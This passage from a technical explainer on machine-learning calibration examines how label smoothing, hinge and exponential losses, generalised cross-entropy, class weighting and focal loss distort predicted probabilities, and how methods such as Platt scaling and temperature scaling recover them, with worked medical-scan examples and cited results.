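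The benefit was much smaller for Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of a model's output. This bound rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls with the width of the last layer. A narrow model with a large vocabulary therefore cannot become very confident, which leaves little overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma2-2B is an exception, because it is narrow and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it improved the most. They attribute this to Gemma 2's limit on the size of its logits. But under their bound, smaller logits raise the minimum entropy, so the limit should make it harder for the model to become overconfident.

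*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two sets of translated questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. On the 42-language set, Gemma2-2B had an ECE of 0.051 before tuning, 0.317 after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, and 0.044 after the same tuning with smoothing. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, ordinary tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing prevented much of the rise. Smoothing sometimes helped only slightly, as on the harder 29-language set, where it lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.159 to 0.153.

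The distortion map may explain very little of these gains, because Huang and colleagues rescale the model's probabilities so that the answer options sum to one. Suppose each option is a single token, the options' true probabilities sum to one, and one option has a true probability of 0.8. A model that exactly minimises the smoothed loss gives that option 0.72 and all the options together 0.90, with the rest spread over the vocabulary. Rescaling removes the distortion, since 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. On a test like this, smoothing can improve calibration only by changing what the model learns from limited data.

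*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) traces part of the overconfidence to training examples that the model could already answer. When Llama3-8B was tuned on such examples, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. The paper's method, CogCalib, adds smoothing or an entropy penalty only to examples whose loss is already below a threshold. The other examples keep the ordinary log loss, so the formula for q above does not describe the resulting predictions. CogCalib reduced the ECE of Llama3-8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

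### Why right and wrong answers become harder to separate

In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a person. The system must rank cases correctly, but its confidence values need not be accurate. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently made the ranking worse, even though it should do no harm here because (1 − α)η + α/K always increases with η.

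Researchers trained two image classifiers and a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, varying only α, the amount of smoothing, between training runs. Smoothing slightly reduced the classifiers' errors when they had to label every image, but increased errors when they could decline doubtful ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifiers trained with smoothing had to decline almost every image to keep errors within a 1% limit.

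In a harder test, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. They then counted the errors among the 9,088 images, a tenth of the total, on which each network was most confident:

| α | Errors, ResNet-50 | Of these, on sketches | Errors, vision transformer | Of these, on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
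| 0 | 168 | 74 | 125 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 296 | 260 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 549 | 357 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 647 | 548 | 294 |

Xia and colleagues also found that the ranking got worse when they trained a small network to classify film reviews with α = 0.6, although its error rate fell. The ranking worsened less on two small datasets of bank and shopping records. They suggest this is because networks fit such simple data more evenly.

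Their explanation concerns networks that fit some inputs better than others. Compared with log loss, smoothing adds a downward push of α(η − 1/K) to the logit of the model's top-ranked label, where η is that label's true probability. Suppose a network with K = 1,000 labels gives its top-ranked label a probability of 0.9 on two inputs, but the true probability is 0.95 on the first and 0.5 on the second. With α = 0.1, the extra push is 0.095 on the first and 0.050 on the second. Smoothing therefore lowers the network's confidence more on the first input, where its answer is more likely to be right.

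This extra push is only part of the total. Log loss alone pushes the first logit up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.40, which separates them by 0.45. With smoothing, both go down, by 0.045 and 0.45, which separates them by 0.405. So smoothing makes the push toward the right order a tenth weaker but does not reverse it. With enough data and training, the network would still order the two inputs correctly, as the formula for q requires. The weaker push explains why an imperfect network ranks inputs less accurately, but a reduction of one tenth seems too small to account for nearly three times as many errors.

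Part of the remainder may come from how smoothing treats single examples. Most training inputs appear once, with one label, so all examples of a class have the same target, whether clear or ambiguous. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that, in linear classifiers, smoothing gives every example a finite best score and training gathers the scores around it. With two labels and α = 0.1, that score is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. With hard labels there is no finite best score, and the scores keep growing if a linear classifier can separate the classes. Müller and colleagues saw similar clustering in deep networks, where smoothing erased much of the information about how closely an image resembled other classes. Without smoothing, these differences between clear and ambiguous examples might help a network rank new inputs.

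Smoothing is also unhelpful on examples that the network gets wrong, because it lowers the logit of the labelled class and slightly raises all the others, including that of the wrongly predicted class. *MaxSup* (2025) proposes penalising the largest logit instead, so that the penalty lowers the predicted class's logit equally whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Normalizing the logits can recover much of the ranking lost in networks already trained with smoothing. Xia and colleagues found that, among these networks' predictions with the same top probability, the wrong ones tended to have a larger top logit. The probabilities don't show this difference because they depend only on the gaps between logits. The researchers divided each input's logits by a measure of their size and ranked inputs by the largest result. This greatly improved selective classification for the smoothed networks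 but made little difference to those trained with log loss, in which right and wrong predictions with the same confidence had similar top logits.

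## Do hinge-style losses leave a probability that can be recovered?

Log loss, focal loss and label smoothing apply to a probability. Boosting and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, instead learn a score f that can be any real number. A positive f means "disease" and a negative f means "healthy". The label y is +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for one without, and the product yf is called the margin. The margin is positive when f has the correct sign, and it grows as f moves further from zero in that direction.

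A margin loss φ(yf) depends only on this product. A positive case costs φ(f) and a negative case costs φ(−f), so the expected loss is

L(η, f) = η φ(f) + (1 − η) φ(−f)

The probability η can be recovered if a user who knows the loss can work it out from the score f that minimises L. The score itself is not a probability and does not need to be read as one.

### The best score under three losses

The hinge loss, which SVMs use, is max(0, 1 − yf). It is zero once the margin reaches 1. Suppose the hundred scans, 80 of them with the disease, have a score somewhere between −1 and 1. Raising the score by 0.01 saves 0.01 on each of the 80 positive scans and adds 0.01 on each of the 20 negative ones, a net saving of 0.6. Above 1 the savings stop but the costs continue, so the best score is exactly 1. With 60 or 99 positive scans, the net saving per step would be 0.2 or 0.98, and it would run out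 at the same place. For f between −1 and 1,

L = η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + f) = 1 − (2η − 1)f

This is linear in f, so the score that minimizes it is 1 when η is above one half and −1 when η is below it.

The squared hinge loss is the square of the hinge loss. Its savings shrink as the score approaches 1, so the score stops where savings and costs balance:

dL/df = −2η(1 − f) + 2(1 − η)(1 + f) = 2(f − (2η − 1))

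The best score f is 2η − 1. For scores between −1 and 1, this loss is a rescaled Brier score, because substituting q = (1 + f)/2 turns it into four times the squared error of q.

The boosting method AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss, e^(−yf). The slope of the expected loss is −ηe^(−f) + (1 − η)e^f, which is zero when e^(2f) = η/(1 − η), so the best score f is half the log-odds.

| True probability η | Best hinge score | Best squared hinge score | Best exponential score |
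|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.30 |

A user can recover the probability η from the squared hinge score as (1 + f)/2 and from the exponential score as 1/(1 + e^(−2f)). The ideal hinge score shows only whether η is above one half. Patients at 60% and 99% risk get the same score, so a hospital could not use it to select patients above 75% risk or to decide whom to treat first. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that minimising the hinge loss gives the best possible classifier but not the best possible ranking of positive cases above negative ones.

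### Reading a score through the wrong link

The ordinary sigmoid is the inverse link for log loss. Applied to the ideal scores above, it gives:

| True probability η | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The squared hinge and exponential models look underconfident, although the exact probabilities can be recovered from their scores. The hinge model looks overconfident at 0.6 and underconfident at 0.8 and 0.99. A model trained with log loss would look overconfident if its scores were converted with the exponential loss's inverse link, which would turn its score of 1.39 for the hundred scans into 0.94.

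### When a correct link exists

Reid and Williamson call a loss on scores proper composite if it is a proper loss applied to a converted score:

loss at score f = proper loss at ψ⁻¹(f)

Here ψ is the link and ψ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a differentiable margin loss, the inverse link follows from setting the slope of L to zero. The slope is ηφ′(f) − (1 − η)φ′(−f), where φ′ is the derivative of φ, so at the minimum

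η = φ′(−f) / (φ′(f) + φ′(−f))

For the squared hinge loss with f between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is −2(1 + f)/−4, which simplifies to (1 + f)/2. For the exponential loss, it is e^f/(e^f + e^(−f)), which equals 1/(1 + e^(−2f)).

The formula always produces a number when its denominator is not zero, but the number is not always η. Write r(f) for the right-hand side and D(f) for −φ′(f) − φ′(−f). The slope of the expected loss is then

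dL/df = (r(f) − η) D(f)

This has the same form as the slope (q − η)w(q) of a proper loss. If D is positive and r rises steadily with f, the slope is negative until r(f) reaches η and positive afterwards, so the minimum is where r(f) = η. To recover η this way, the loss must be differentiable, its slopes at f and −f must not cancel or both be zero, and r must keep rising. The squared hinge breaks the last condition because r stays at 1 for every score above 1, but this is harmless because all those scores mean certainty.

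With the hinge loss, η cannot be recovered from the best score. When f is between −1 and 1, the loss has slope −1 at both f and −f, so r is one half throughout. Above 1, r is 1. The loss has a corner at f = 1, where r jumps from one half to 1, so every η between one half and 1 has the same best score, f = 1.

Rounding off the corner restores the link, but only just. Reid and Williamson consider a family of smooth losses that approach the hinge, and find that the probability estimates collapse to one half in the limit. One such family is

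φ(m) = (1/a) log(1 + e^(a(1 − m)))

where m is the margin and a larger a makes the corner sharper. With a = 10, the best scores at η = 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 are 0.93, 1.11 and 1.46. With a = 100 they are 0.993, 1.011 and 1.046. A user can still recover η from these scores in principle, but a training error of 0.02 would be enough to confuse a 60% risk with an 80% one.

Smoothness alone does not make the probability recoverable either. The loss 1/(1 + e^(yf)) is smooth, but its slope is the same at f and −f, so r is again one half everywhere. This loss is absolute error on the sigmoid of the score, and the expected loss keeps falling as the score goes to infinity.

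### Losses that are improper only when read directly

Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016), in *Composite Multiclass Losses*, extended proper composite losses from two labels to many. Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025), in *Calm Composite Losses*, used this framework to examine losses whose properness no one had checked. They found that several are improper if a user projects the model's output onto the set of valid probabilities and reads the result as the true probabilities. They also proved that the same losses are strictly proper composite with a suitable link, so a different conversion of the output gives the true probabilities. Similarly, the focal loss's output can't be read directly as the true probabilities, but its inverse map recovers them.

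Their proof relies on a condition they call calmness. Any loss that meets it has a strictly proper composite form, and they give the general formula for the inverse link. Calmness is a sufficient condition, so a loss without it may still have a link.

"Not proper" therefore describes a loss together with a way of reading its output. Squaring the odds of an ideal cubed-error output recovers η, but no formula can recover η from the ideal hinge score.

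### Platt's fitted sigmoid

People nevertheless get useful probabilities from SVMs, and have done so since the 1990s. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood*, left the SVM as it was and fitted a sigmoid to its scores afterwards:

probability of the positive class = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B))

Platt scaling fits A and B by minimising log loss on a set of labelled cases. A is normally negative, so that higher scores mean higher probabilities. With A = −1 and B = 0, the formula is the ordinary sigmoid, and with A = −2 and B = 0, it is the inverse link of the exponential loss. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe as a one-parameter variant of Platt's method, keeps B at 0. A nonzero B shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so Platt scaling can also correct a bias towards one class.

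Training with log loss gives probabilities directly. But an SVM's decisions depend on only some of its training examples, which keeps the model small, and a log-loss version loses this advantage.

Platt chose the sigmoid because, within each class, the density of real SVM scores seemed to vary exponentially with the score f. If that density is proportional to e^(cf) among positive cases and to e^(−df) among negative ones, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of (c + d)f plus a constant. These log-odds are linear in f, as the sigmoid assumes.

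A and B must be fitted on cases the SVM was not trained on, because training places many examples at a margin of exactly 1, where new examples do not cluster. Platt suggested reserving 30% of the data for fitting the sigmoid, or using three-fold cross-validation. He also replaced the targets 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. For 80 positive and 20 negative cases, the targets are 0.988 and 0.045. This is a mild form of label smoothing that weakens as the calibration set grows. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later replaced his fitting procedure with one that avoids numerical difficulties and converges in theory.

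On three datasets, Platt compared the SVM plus sigmoid with a similar model trained on regularised log loss. The two gave probabilities of comparable quality, and neither was consistently better.

### Why a limited SVM reveals more than an ideal one

The ideal hinge score assumes a model that can give each input its best score. Suppose a blood marker takes the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and that 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 99% of patients at those values have the disease. Such a model would minimise the hinge loss by giving a score of −1 to the three negative values and 1 to the three positive ones. A sigmoid fitted to these scores can only return the average risk in each group, which is 0.80 for every patient with a positive marker value.

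Now restrict the model to scores of the form f = w × marker. The expected hinge loss is lowest at w = 0.5. A larger w would push patients with a marker of 2 past a score of 1, where the positive cases among them save nothing more and the negative ones keep adding to the loss. The scores for markers of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in the same order as the risks:

| True probability η | Score, limited model | Fitted sigmoid, limited model | Fitted sigmoid, flexible model |
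|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The limited model cannot jump from −1 to 1 at the boundary, so its score climbs gradually, and patients further from the boundary tend to have clearer diagnoses. The scores contain information about η only because the model is restricted in this way and risk rises with distance from the boundary.

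Franc, Zien and Schölkopf (2011) note in *Support Vector Machines as Probabilistic Models* that an SVM's score converges to the sign of η − 1/2 as the amount of data grows, under certain conditions on the SVM's flexibility and regularisation (its penalty on complexity). With finite data, the scores usually cover a much wider range. The convergence result does not apply to the widely used linear SVM, because a linear function is too simple to reproduce the ideal classifier.

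Franc and colleagues also build a probabilistic model in which SVM training gives the most likely direction of the boundary. When both classes have equal weight, the log-odds in this model equal f between −1 and 1, and (1 + f)/2 above 1. The sigmoid is therefore exact inside the margin and roughly right outside it. But the model assumes a particular kind of input distribution, which real data need not follow. For the blood marker, it would give probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.78, which is much too low at the highest score. Fitting A to labelled cases corrects some of that error.

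### Ten learning methods on eight problems

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared the probabilities from ten learning methods, including SVMs, boosting, neural networks and naive Bayes. They trained the methods on 4,000 cases from each of eight binary classification problems, in areas such as letter recognition, particle physics and medicine, and drew reliability diagrams on large test sets.

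SVMs and boosted models produced an S-shaped curve. Their predictions clustered in the middle of the range, so cases predicted somewhat above one half were positive more often than predicted, and cases somewhat below were positive less often. Boosted decision trees produced this curve on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, the best model had stopped after four rounds of boosting, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana report that more rounds would have produced the same shape.

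They attribute the S shape to methods that maximise margins, but their rescaling of scores to between 0 and 1 also contributes to it. For SVMs they used (f − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score). This linear rescaling is not the inverse link of either the log loss or the exponential loss. For example, ideal exponential-loss scores for true probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 range from −2.30 to 2.30. Rescaling them turns a true probability of 0.8 into 0.65 and one of 0.95 into 0.82, so the S shape would appear even if a model's scores were perfect.

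Naive Bayes showed the opposite pattern, an inverted S with predictions pushed towards 0 and 1. This distortion comes from the false assumption that features are independent within each class, not from a margin loss. When features overlap, the method counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a symptom raises the odds of disease to 4 to 1. If the records list that symptom under two names, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 twice and gets 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.8.

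Random forests, which average many decision trees, also don't use a margin loss, yet they showed a weaker S-shaped distortion on some problems. Their average can be 0 only if every tree predicts 0, so disagreement between trees pulls extreme predictions towards the middle.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits any rising step function instead of a sigmoid, both greatly improved the probabilities from the SVMs and boosted models. After calibration, boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities of all the methods. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, and isotonic regression was at least as good from 1,000 upwards. Isotonic regression also suited naive Bayes better, because a sigmoid cannot correct an inverted-S-shaped distortion. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, later used a different family of curves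 that is as easy to fit as Platt's sigmoid and gave better results for both naive Bayes and AdaBoost.

### When the theoretical link fails

Boosting allows a direct test of the theory because the exponential loss has a known inverse link. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) applied the inverse link to boosted stumps, which are decision trees with a single split, and to boosted full decision trees on the same eight problems. The table gives the average log loss on test data, where lower is better. The unconverted output is each model's share of the weighted vote.

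| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss, unconverted output | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Exponential loss, theoretical inverse link | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Exponential loss, Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Log loss during boosting | 0.491 | 0.499 |

For stumps, the theoretical link worked almost as well as Platt's fitted sigmoid and needed no calibration data. For full trees, its probabilities were worse than the unconverted output. Full trees can separate the training cases perfectly, and once they do, larger scores always lower the training loss. The link turns these inflated scores into probabilities near 0 and 1, even for new cases whose outcome is uncertain.

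Log loss is strictly proper, but switching to it did not solve this problem because boosting drove the predictions to the same extremes. Platt scaling helped because it uses cases outside the training set to estimate the probability that corresponds to each score. The theoretical link, like the focal loss's inverse map, is exact only at the risk minimiser, and the boosted trees had fitted their 4,000 training cases instead of reaching that minimiser.

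## Which losses exaggerate confidence or tilt it towards one class?

Absolute loss is 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the true class. With two labels, it is the power-error loss with p = 1, so its expected value is linear in the reported probability, and the best report is 1 whenever η is above one half. With K labels, the expected loss is 1 − Σ η_k q_k, where η_k and q_k are the true and reported probabilities of label k. Moving probability from any other label to the most likely one lowers the expected loss, so the optimum puts all the probability on the most likely label, and no formula can recover η from it.

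### The accuracy of a sampled answer

The sum Σ η_k q_k is also the chance that a model answers correctly when it draws a label at random from its reported probabilities, because it draws label k with probability q_k and that label is correct with probability η_k. Minimising absolute loss is therefore the same as maximising the expected accuracy of a sampled answer, as Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues point out in *On the alpha-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model* (2020). If a model reports 0.8 for the hundred scans, 80 of them with the disease, its sampled answers are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If it reports 1, they are right 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct sampled answers maximises the same quantity.

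Like absolute loss, the error count is an error rate, but it measures only how often the model's top choice is wrong, so reports of 0.8 and 1 get the same score. The error count is therefore proper, unlike absolute loss.

Absolute loss is now used for language models. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models with several losses, including −q (absolute loss without the constant) and −q^10. Both did better than log loss where the model was already strong, but worse where it was weak. A model that exactly minimised either loss would put all its probability on the most likely next token, even where the text could reasonably continue in several ways.

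### Generalised cross-entropy

Absolute loss first attracted interest as a protection against wrong labels. For any prediction, its values over all K labels add up to K − 1. If labelling errors are spread evenly over the other classes, they therefore only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the minimiser stays the same as long as the share of wrong labels is below 1 − 1/K.

The drawback is slow training. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on small pictures in 100 classes. With absolute loss, its best accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.3%. With log loss, it reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

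(1 − q^κ)/κ

The exponent κ lies between 0 and 1. As κ approaches 0, the formula becomes −log q, and at κ = 1 it is absolute loss.

To find the best report, we minimise Σ η_k(1 − q_k^κ)/κ while keeping the reports' sum at 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one label to another must make no difference, so η_k q_k^(κ−1) has to be equal for all labels. This gives

q_k ∝ η_k^(1/(1−κ))

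With two labels, this is a stretch of the log-odds:

log-odds of q = (log-odds of η) / (1 − κ)

| κ | Best report at η = 0.6 | at η = 0.8 | at η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99995 |
| 1 (absolute loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the power 1/(1 − κ) is above 1, it can only raise the top probability, so an exact minimiser is never underconfident, however many labels there are. At κ = 0.7, true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. The correction is also simpler than for focal loss, because GCE raises the ratio between any two labels' probabilities to the same power. Temperature scaling with T = 1/(1 − κ), or 3.33 at κ = 0.7, therefore undoes the distortion exactly for any number of labels.

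### Why robustness and exaggeration go together

The slope of log loss is −1/q and the slope of GCE is −q^κ/q. GCE thus multiplies each example's influence on training by q^κ, which is small when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. (Focal loss does the reverse and favours such examples.)

Suppose a model outputs 0.8 for every scan. Under log loss, the 80 positive scans pull the output up with a total force of 80/0.8 = 100, and the 20 negative scans pull it down with a total force of 20/0.2 = 100. With κ = 0.7, the upward force falls to 86 and the downward force to 32, so the output rises until the two balance at 0.99.

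Suppose that all hundred patients have the disease and the 20 negative labels are clerical errors. The prediction of 0.99 is then much closer to the truth than log loss's 0.8. If those 20 patients are healthy, 0.99 is a serious exaggeration. The training data are identical in both cases, so adjusting the loss cannot reveal which one is true.

*Being Properly Improper* (Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, 2021) develops this stretching into a theory of how to correct for noisy labels. Randomly flipped labels pull η towards one half, as label smoothing does, and a stretch can push it back. But the right amount of stretch depends on the true probability. If 10% of labels are flipped, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and needs κ = 0.38 to restore it, while 0.60 becomes 0.58 and needs only κ = 0.20. A model trained with GCE at κ = 0.7 would report 0.998 and 0.75, exaggerating both probabilities even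 though the labels are noisy.

### GCE on clean and noisy pictures

In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with log loss and GCE, five times each, on clean labels and on labels with random errors. They chose κ by cross-validation. The table gives the percentage static calibration error, a variant of ECE that uses the probabilities of all classes instead of only the top one.

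| Pictures | Log loss, clean | GCE, clean | Log loss, 40% noise | GCE, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 classes | 5.3 | 5.5 | 33.5 | 8.6 |
| Objects, 10 classes | 5.7 | 6.1 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| House numbers, 10 classes | 4.2 | 2.6 | 32.6 | 5.3 |
| Objects, 100 classes | 22.2 | 22.9 | 6.1 | 37.2 |

On clean labels, GCE made little difference. This is a weak test of the formula, because most of these pictures are unambiguous, and a true probability of 1 stays at 1 however much the loss exaggerates confidence.

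With 40% label noise, an exact minimiser of log loss would assign a probability of only about 0.6 even when the true label is certain. The log-loss networks classified 77 to 91% of test pictures correctly in the three ten-class sets, so their large calibration errors are probably due to underconfidence, which GCE's stretch would reduce. On 100 classes, the calibration result reversed. GCE was more accurate than log loss, at 51% against 42%, but its calibration error was six times as large, most likely from overconfidence. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, a 2026 comparison of noise-robust losses on 2,731 signs, also found that GCE was the most accurate loss and the worst calibrated at 20% noise, with an ECE of 0.37.

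Bondugula and colleagues give no figures for GCE after recalibration. Applying T = 1/(1 − κ) would recover only the probability of the recorded label, which may not be the correct one. To estimate the probability of the correct label, a user needs to fit T on some correctly labelled examples.

### Weighting one class more than the other

Class weighting changes the reports in a different way. When a disease is rare, a classifier can be right 98% of the time by always answering "healthy", so developers often multiply the loss on positive cases by a weight w. With log loss,

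L = −wη log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = w × η/(1 − η)

log-odds of q = log-odds of η + log w

The weight adds a constant to the log-odds, whereas GCE multiplies them. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, credits this result to Charles Elkan and proves it for every strictly proper loss. The weighted loss is equivalent to the ordinary loss on a population where the ratio of positive to negative cases is w times as high. A developer can create such a population by resampling. With w = 3, they could triple every positive case (oversampling) or discard two thirds of the negative ones (undersampling), and the best reports would be the same.

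With w = 3, a true disease probability of 0.8 becomes 0.92 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.43. The model is overconfident in "disease" for the first patient and underconfident in "healthy" for the second, giving it 0.57 instead of 0.80. Both errors come from the same tilt towards "disease". The tilt can also change the favoured answer, since a true disease probability of 0.4 becomes 0.67.

The change in reported probability is often deliberate. A report of 0.5 now corresponds to a true risk of 0.25, which is the right threshold for treatment if missing a case is three times as bad as a false alarm. But an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.25 makes the same decisions and keeps its probabilities correct. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on imbalanced data, makes this argument for moving the threshold.

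A user who knows w can undo the tilt by subtracting log w from the log-odds:

η = q / (q + w(1 − q))

For the scans, this turns 0.92 back into 0.8. With more than two labels, the user divides each reported probability by its class weight and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperature scaling cannot undo the tilt. A pure tilt with w = 3 gives the calibration line an intercept of −log 3, or −1.10, and a slope of 1.

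### Chest X-rays with three weights

In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labelled as pneumonia. They trained deep networks with weights equivalent to w = 1, 9 and 99. For a patient with a 2% risk of pneumonia, the formula predicts that these networks will report probabilities of 0.02, 0.16 and 0.67.

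The unweighted networks were well calibrated, and the weighted ones followed the predicted curves closely. Subtracting log w brought the weighted networks' confidence back to the observed pneumonia rates without any calibration data. Caplin and colleagues show this in plots but don't give an ECE. They also averaged the predictions of several networks, which helps the formula fit by removing random training error.

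### Resampling and decision trees

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports the best recent figures for calibration error before and after correction. Liu trained random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, with ten random seeds, and balanced the classes in several ways, including SMOTE, which creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones.

| Training | Average ECE |
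|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 |

Platt scaling cut the error of the SMOTE models by about two thirds, to well below that of the models trained on the original data, so it must have corrected more than the effect of SMOTE. It probably also corrected the overconfidence of the boosted trees. The analytic correction, which works for undersampling, failed for SMOTE because SMOTE's artificial cases change where the positives lie as well as how many there are.

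In theory, class weights and undersampling should have had the same effect. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, but the way the trees were grown could also explain it. If positive cases have weight w, a leaf with n₊ positive and n₋ negative training cases predicts wn₊/(wn₊ + n₋). Liu's random forests kept splitting until nearly every leaf held a single class, and a single-class leaf predicts 0 or 1 regardless of w. Copying positive cases doesn't change these leaves much either, but discarding negative cases does.

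The worst result was on a dataset with 70 negative cases for each positive one, where undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because a balanced random subsample of that size did equally badly. But balancing gave that subsample the same tilt towards the positive class. With w = 70, even a perfect minimiser would predict 0.5 for a patient at the average risk of 1.4%, so the tilt alone could produce an error this large.

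Clinical data give little reason to accept this drawback. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing the classes did not improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and it raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. It also changed both the slope and the intercept of the calibration curve, so subtracting log w would not have fully corrected the models' calibration.

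### When the weight is in the thousands

Goto studied a bank's recommendation system, which ranks 24 products by how likely each customer is to add them. A common method weights each product by its ratio of negative to positive cases, which ranged from 78 to over 8 million in this system. Because these weights differ between products, they favour the rarest ones, whereas a single weight shared by all products would leave their order unchanged.

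The weights cut a boosted-tree model's ranking score from 0.808 to 0.117, where 1 is perfect. Adding log w to the unweighted model's log-odds reproduced only 23% of that drop, compared with 98% for a neural network on the same data. The formula fit the trees poorly because the huge weights pushed 16.6% of their predictions so close to 1 that the computer stored them as exactly 1. Subtracting log w cannot separate these tied predictions. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each product on held-out data, raised the ranking score to 0.784.

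## Why do trained networks often depart from the predicted distortion?

An exact minimiser of the focal loss is underconfident whenever its top probability is above one half. Yet many networks trained with the focal loss are better calibrated than networks trained with log loss, which is strictly proper. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained nine image classifiers and two text classifiers with several losses. The focal loss with γ = 3 gave a lower ECE than log loss in ten of the eleven cases, at similar accuracy. The table shows five of these cases, with ECE in percent and, in brackets, the temperature that minimised ECE. A temperature above 1 means the network was overconfident.

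| Network and task | Log loss | Brier score | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, small pictures in 10 classes | 4.4 (2.5) | 1.8 (1.1) | 1.5 (1.1) |
| ResNet-50, small pictures in 100 classes | 17.5 (2.1) | 6.5 (1.1) | 5.1 (1.1) |
| ResNet-50, pictures in 200 classes | 15.3 (1.4) | 4.4 (0.9) | 1.9 (1.0) |
| Convolutional network, newsgroup posts in 20 classes | 17.9 (3.4) | 13.6 (2.3) | 8.7 (1.5) |
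| Tree-LSTM, film reviews in 2 classes | 7.4 (1.8) | 9.0 (2.5) | 16.1 (0.5) |

### Two errors that cancel

Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that some value of γ above 0 may give the lowest ECE because, at that value, the underconfidence from the focal loss cancels the overconfidence from overfitting.

The film reviews allow a rough check of this idea because they have only two labels. According to the straight-line formula of Komisarenko and Kull, the focal loss with γ = 3 then divides the log-odds by about 3.7. The log-loss network needed a temperature of 1.8, so overfitting had multiplied its log-odds by about 1.8. If overfitting did the same to the focal-loss network, its log-odds would be 1.8/3.7 = 0.49 times the true ones, and the best temperature would also be 0.49. Mukhoti and colleagues found 0.5. This match could be luck, especially as they searched temperatures in steps of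 0.1, and overfitting need not be equally strong under both losses. But on this task the bias of the loss was clearly larger than the effect of overfitting, so the network was underconfident.

### How the overconfidence develops

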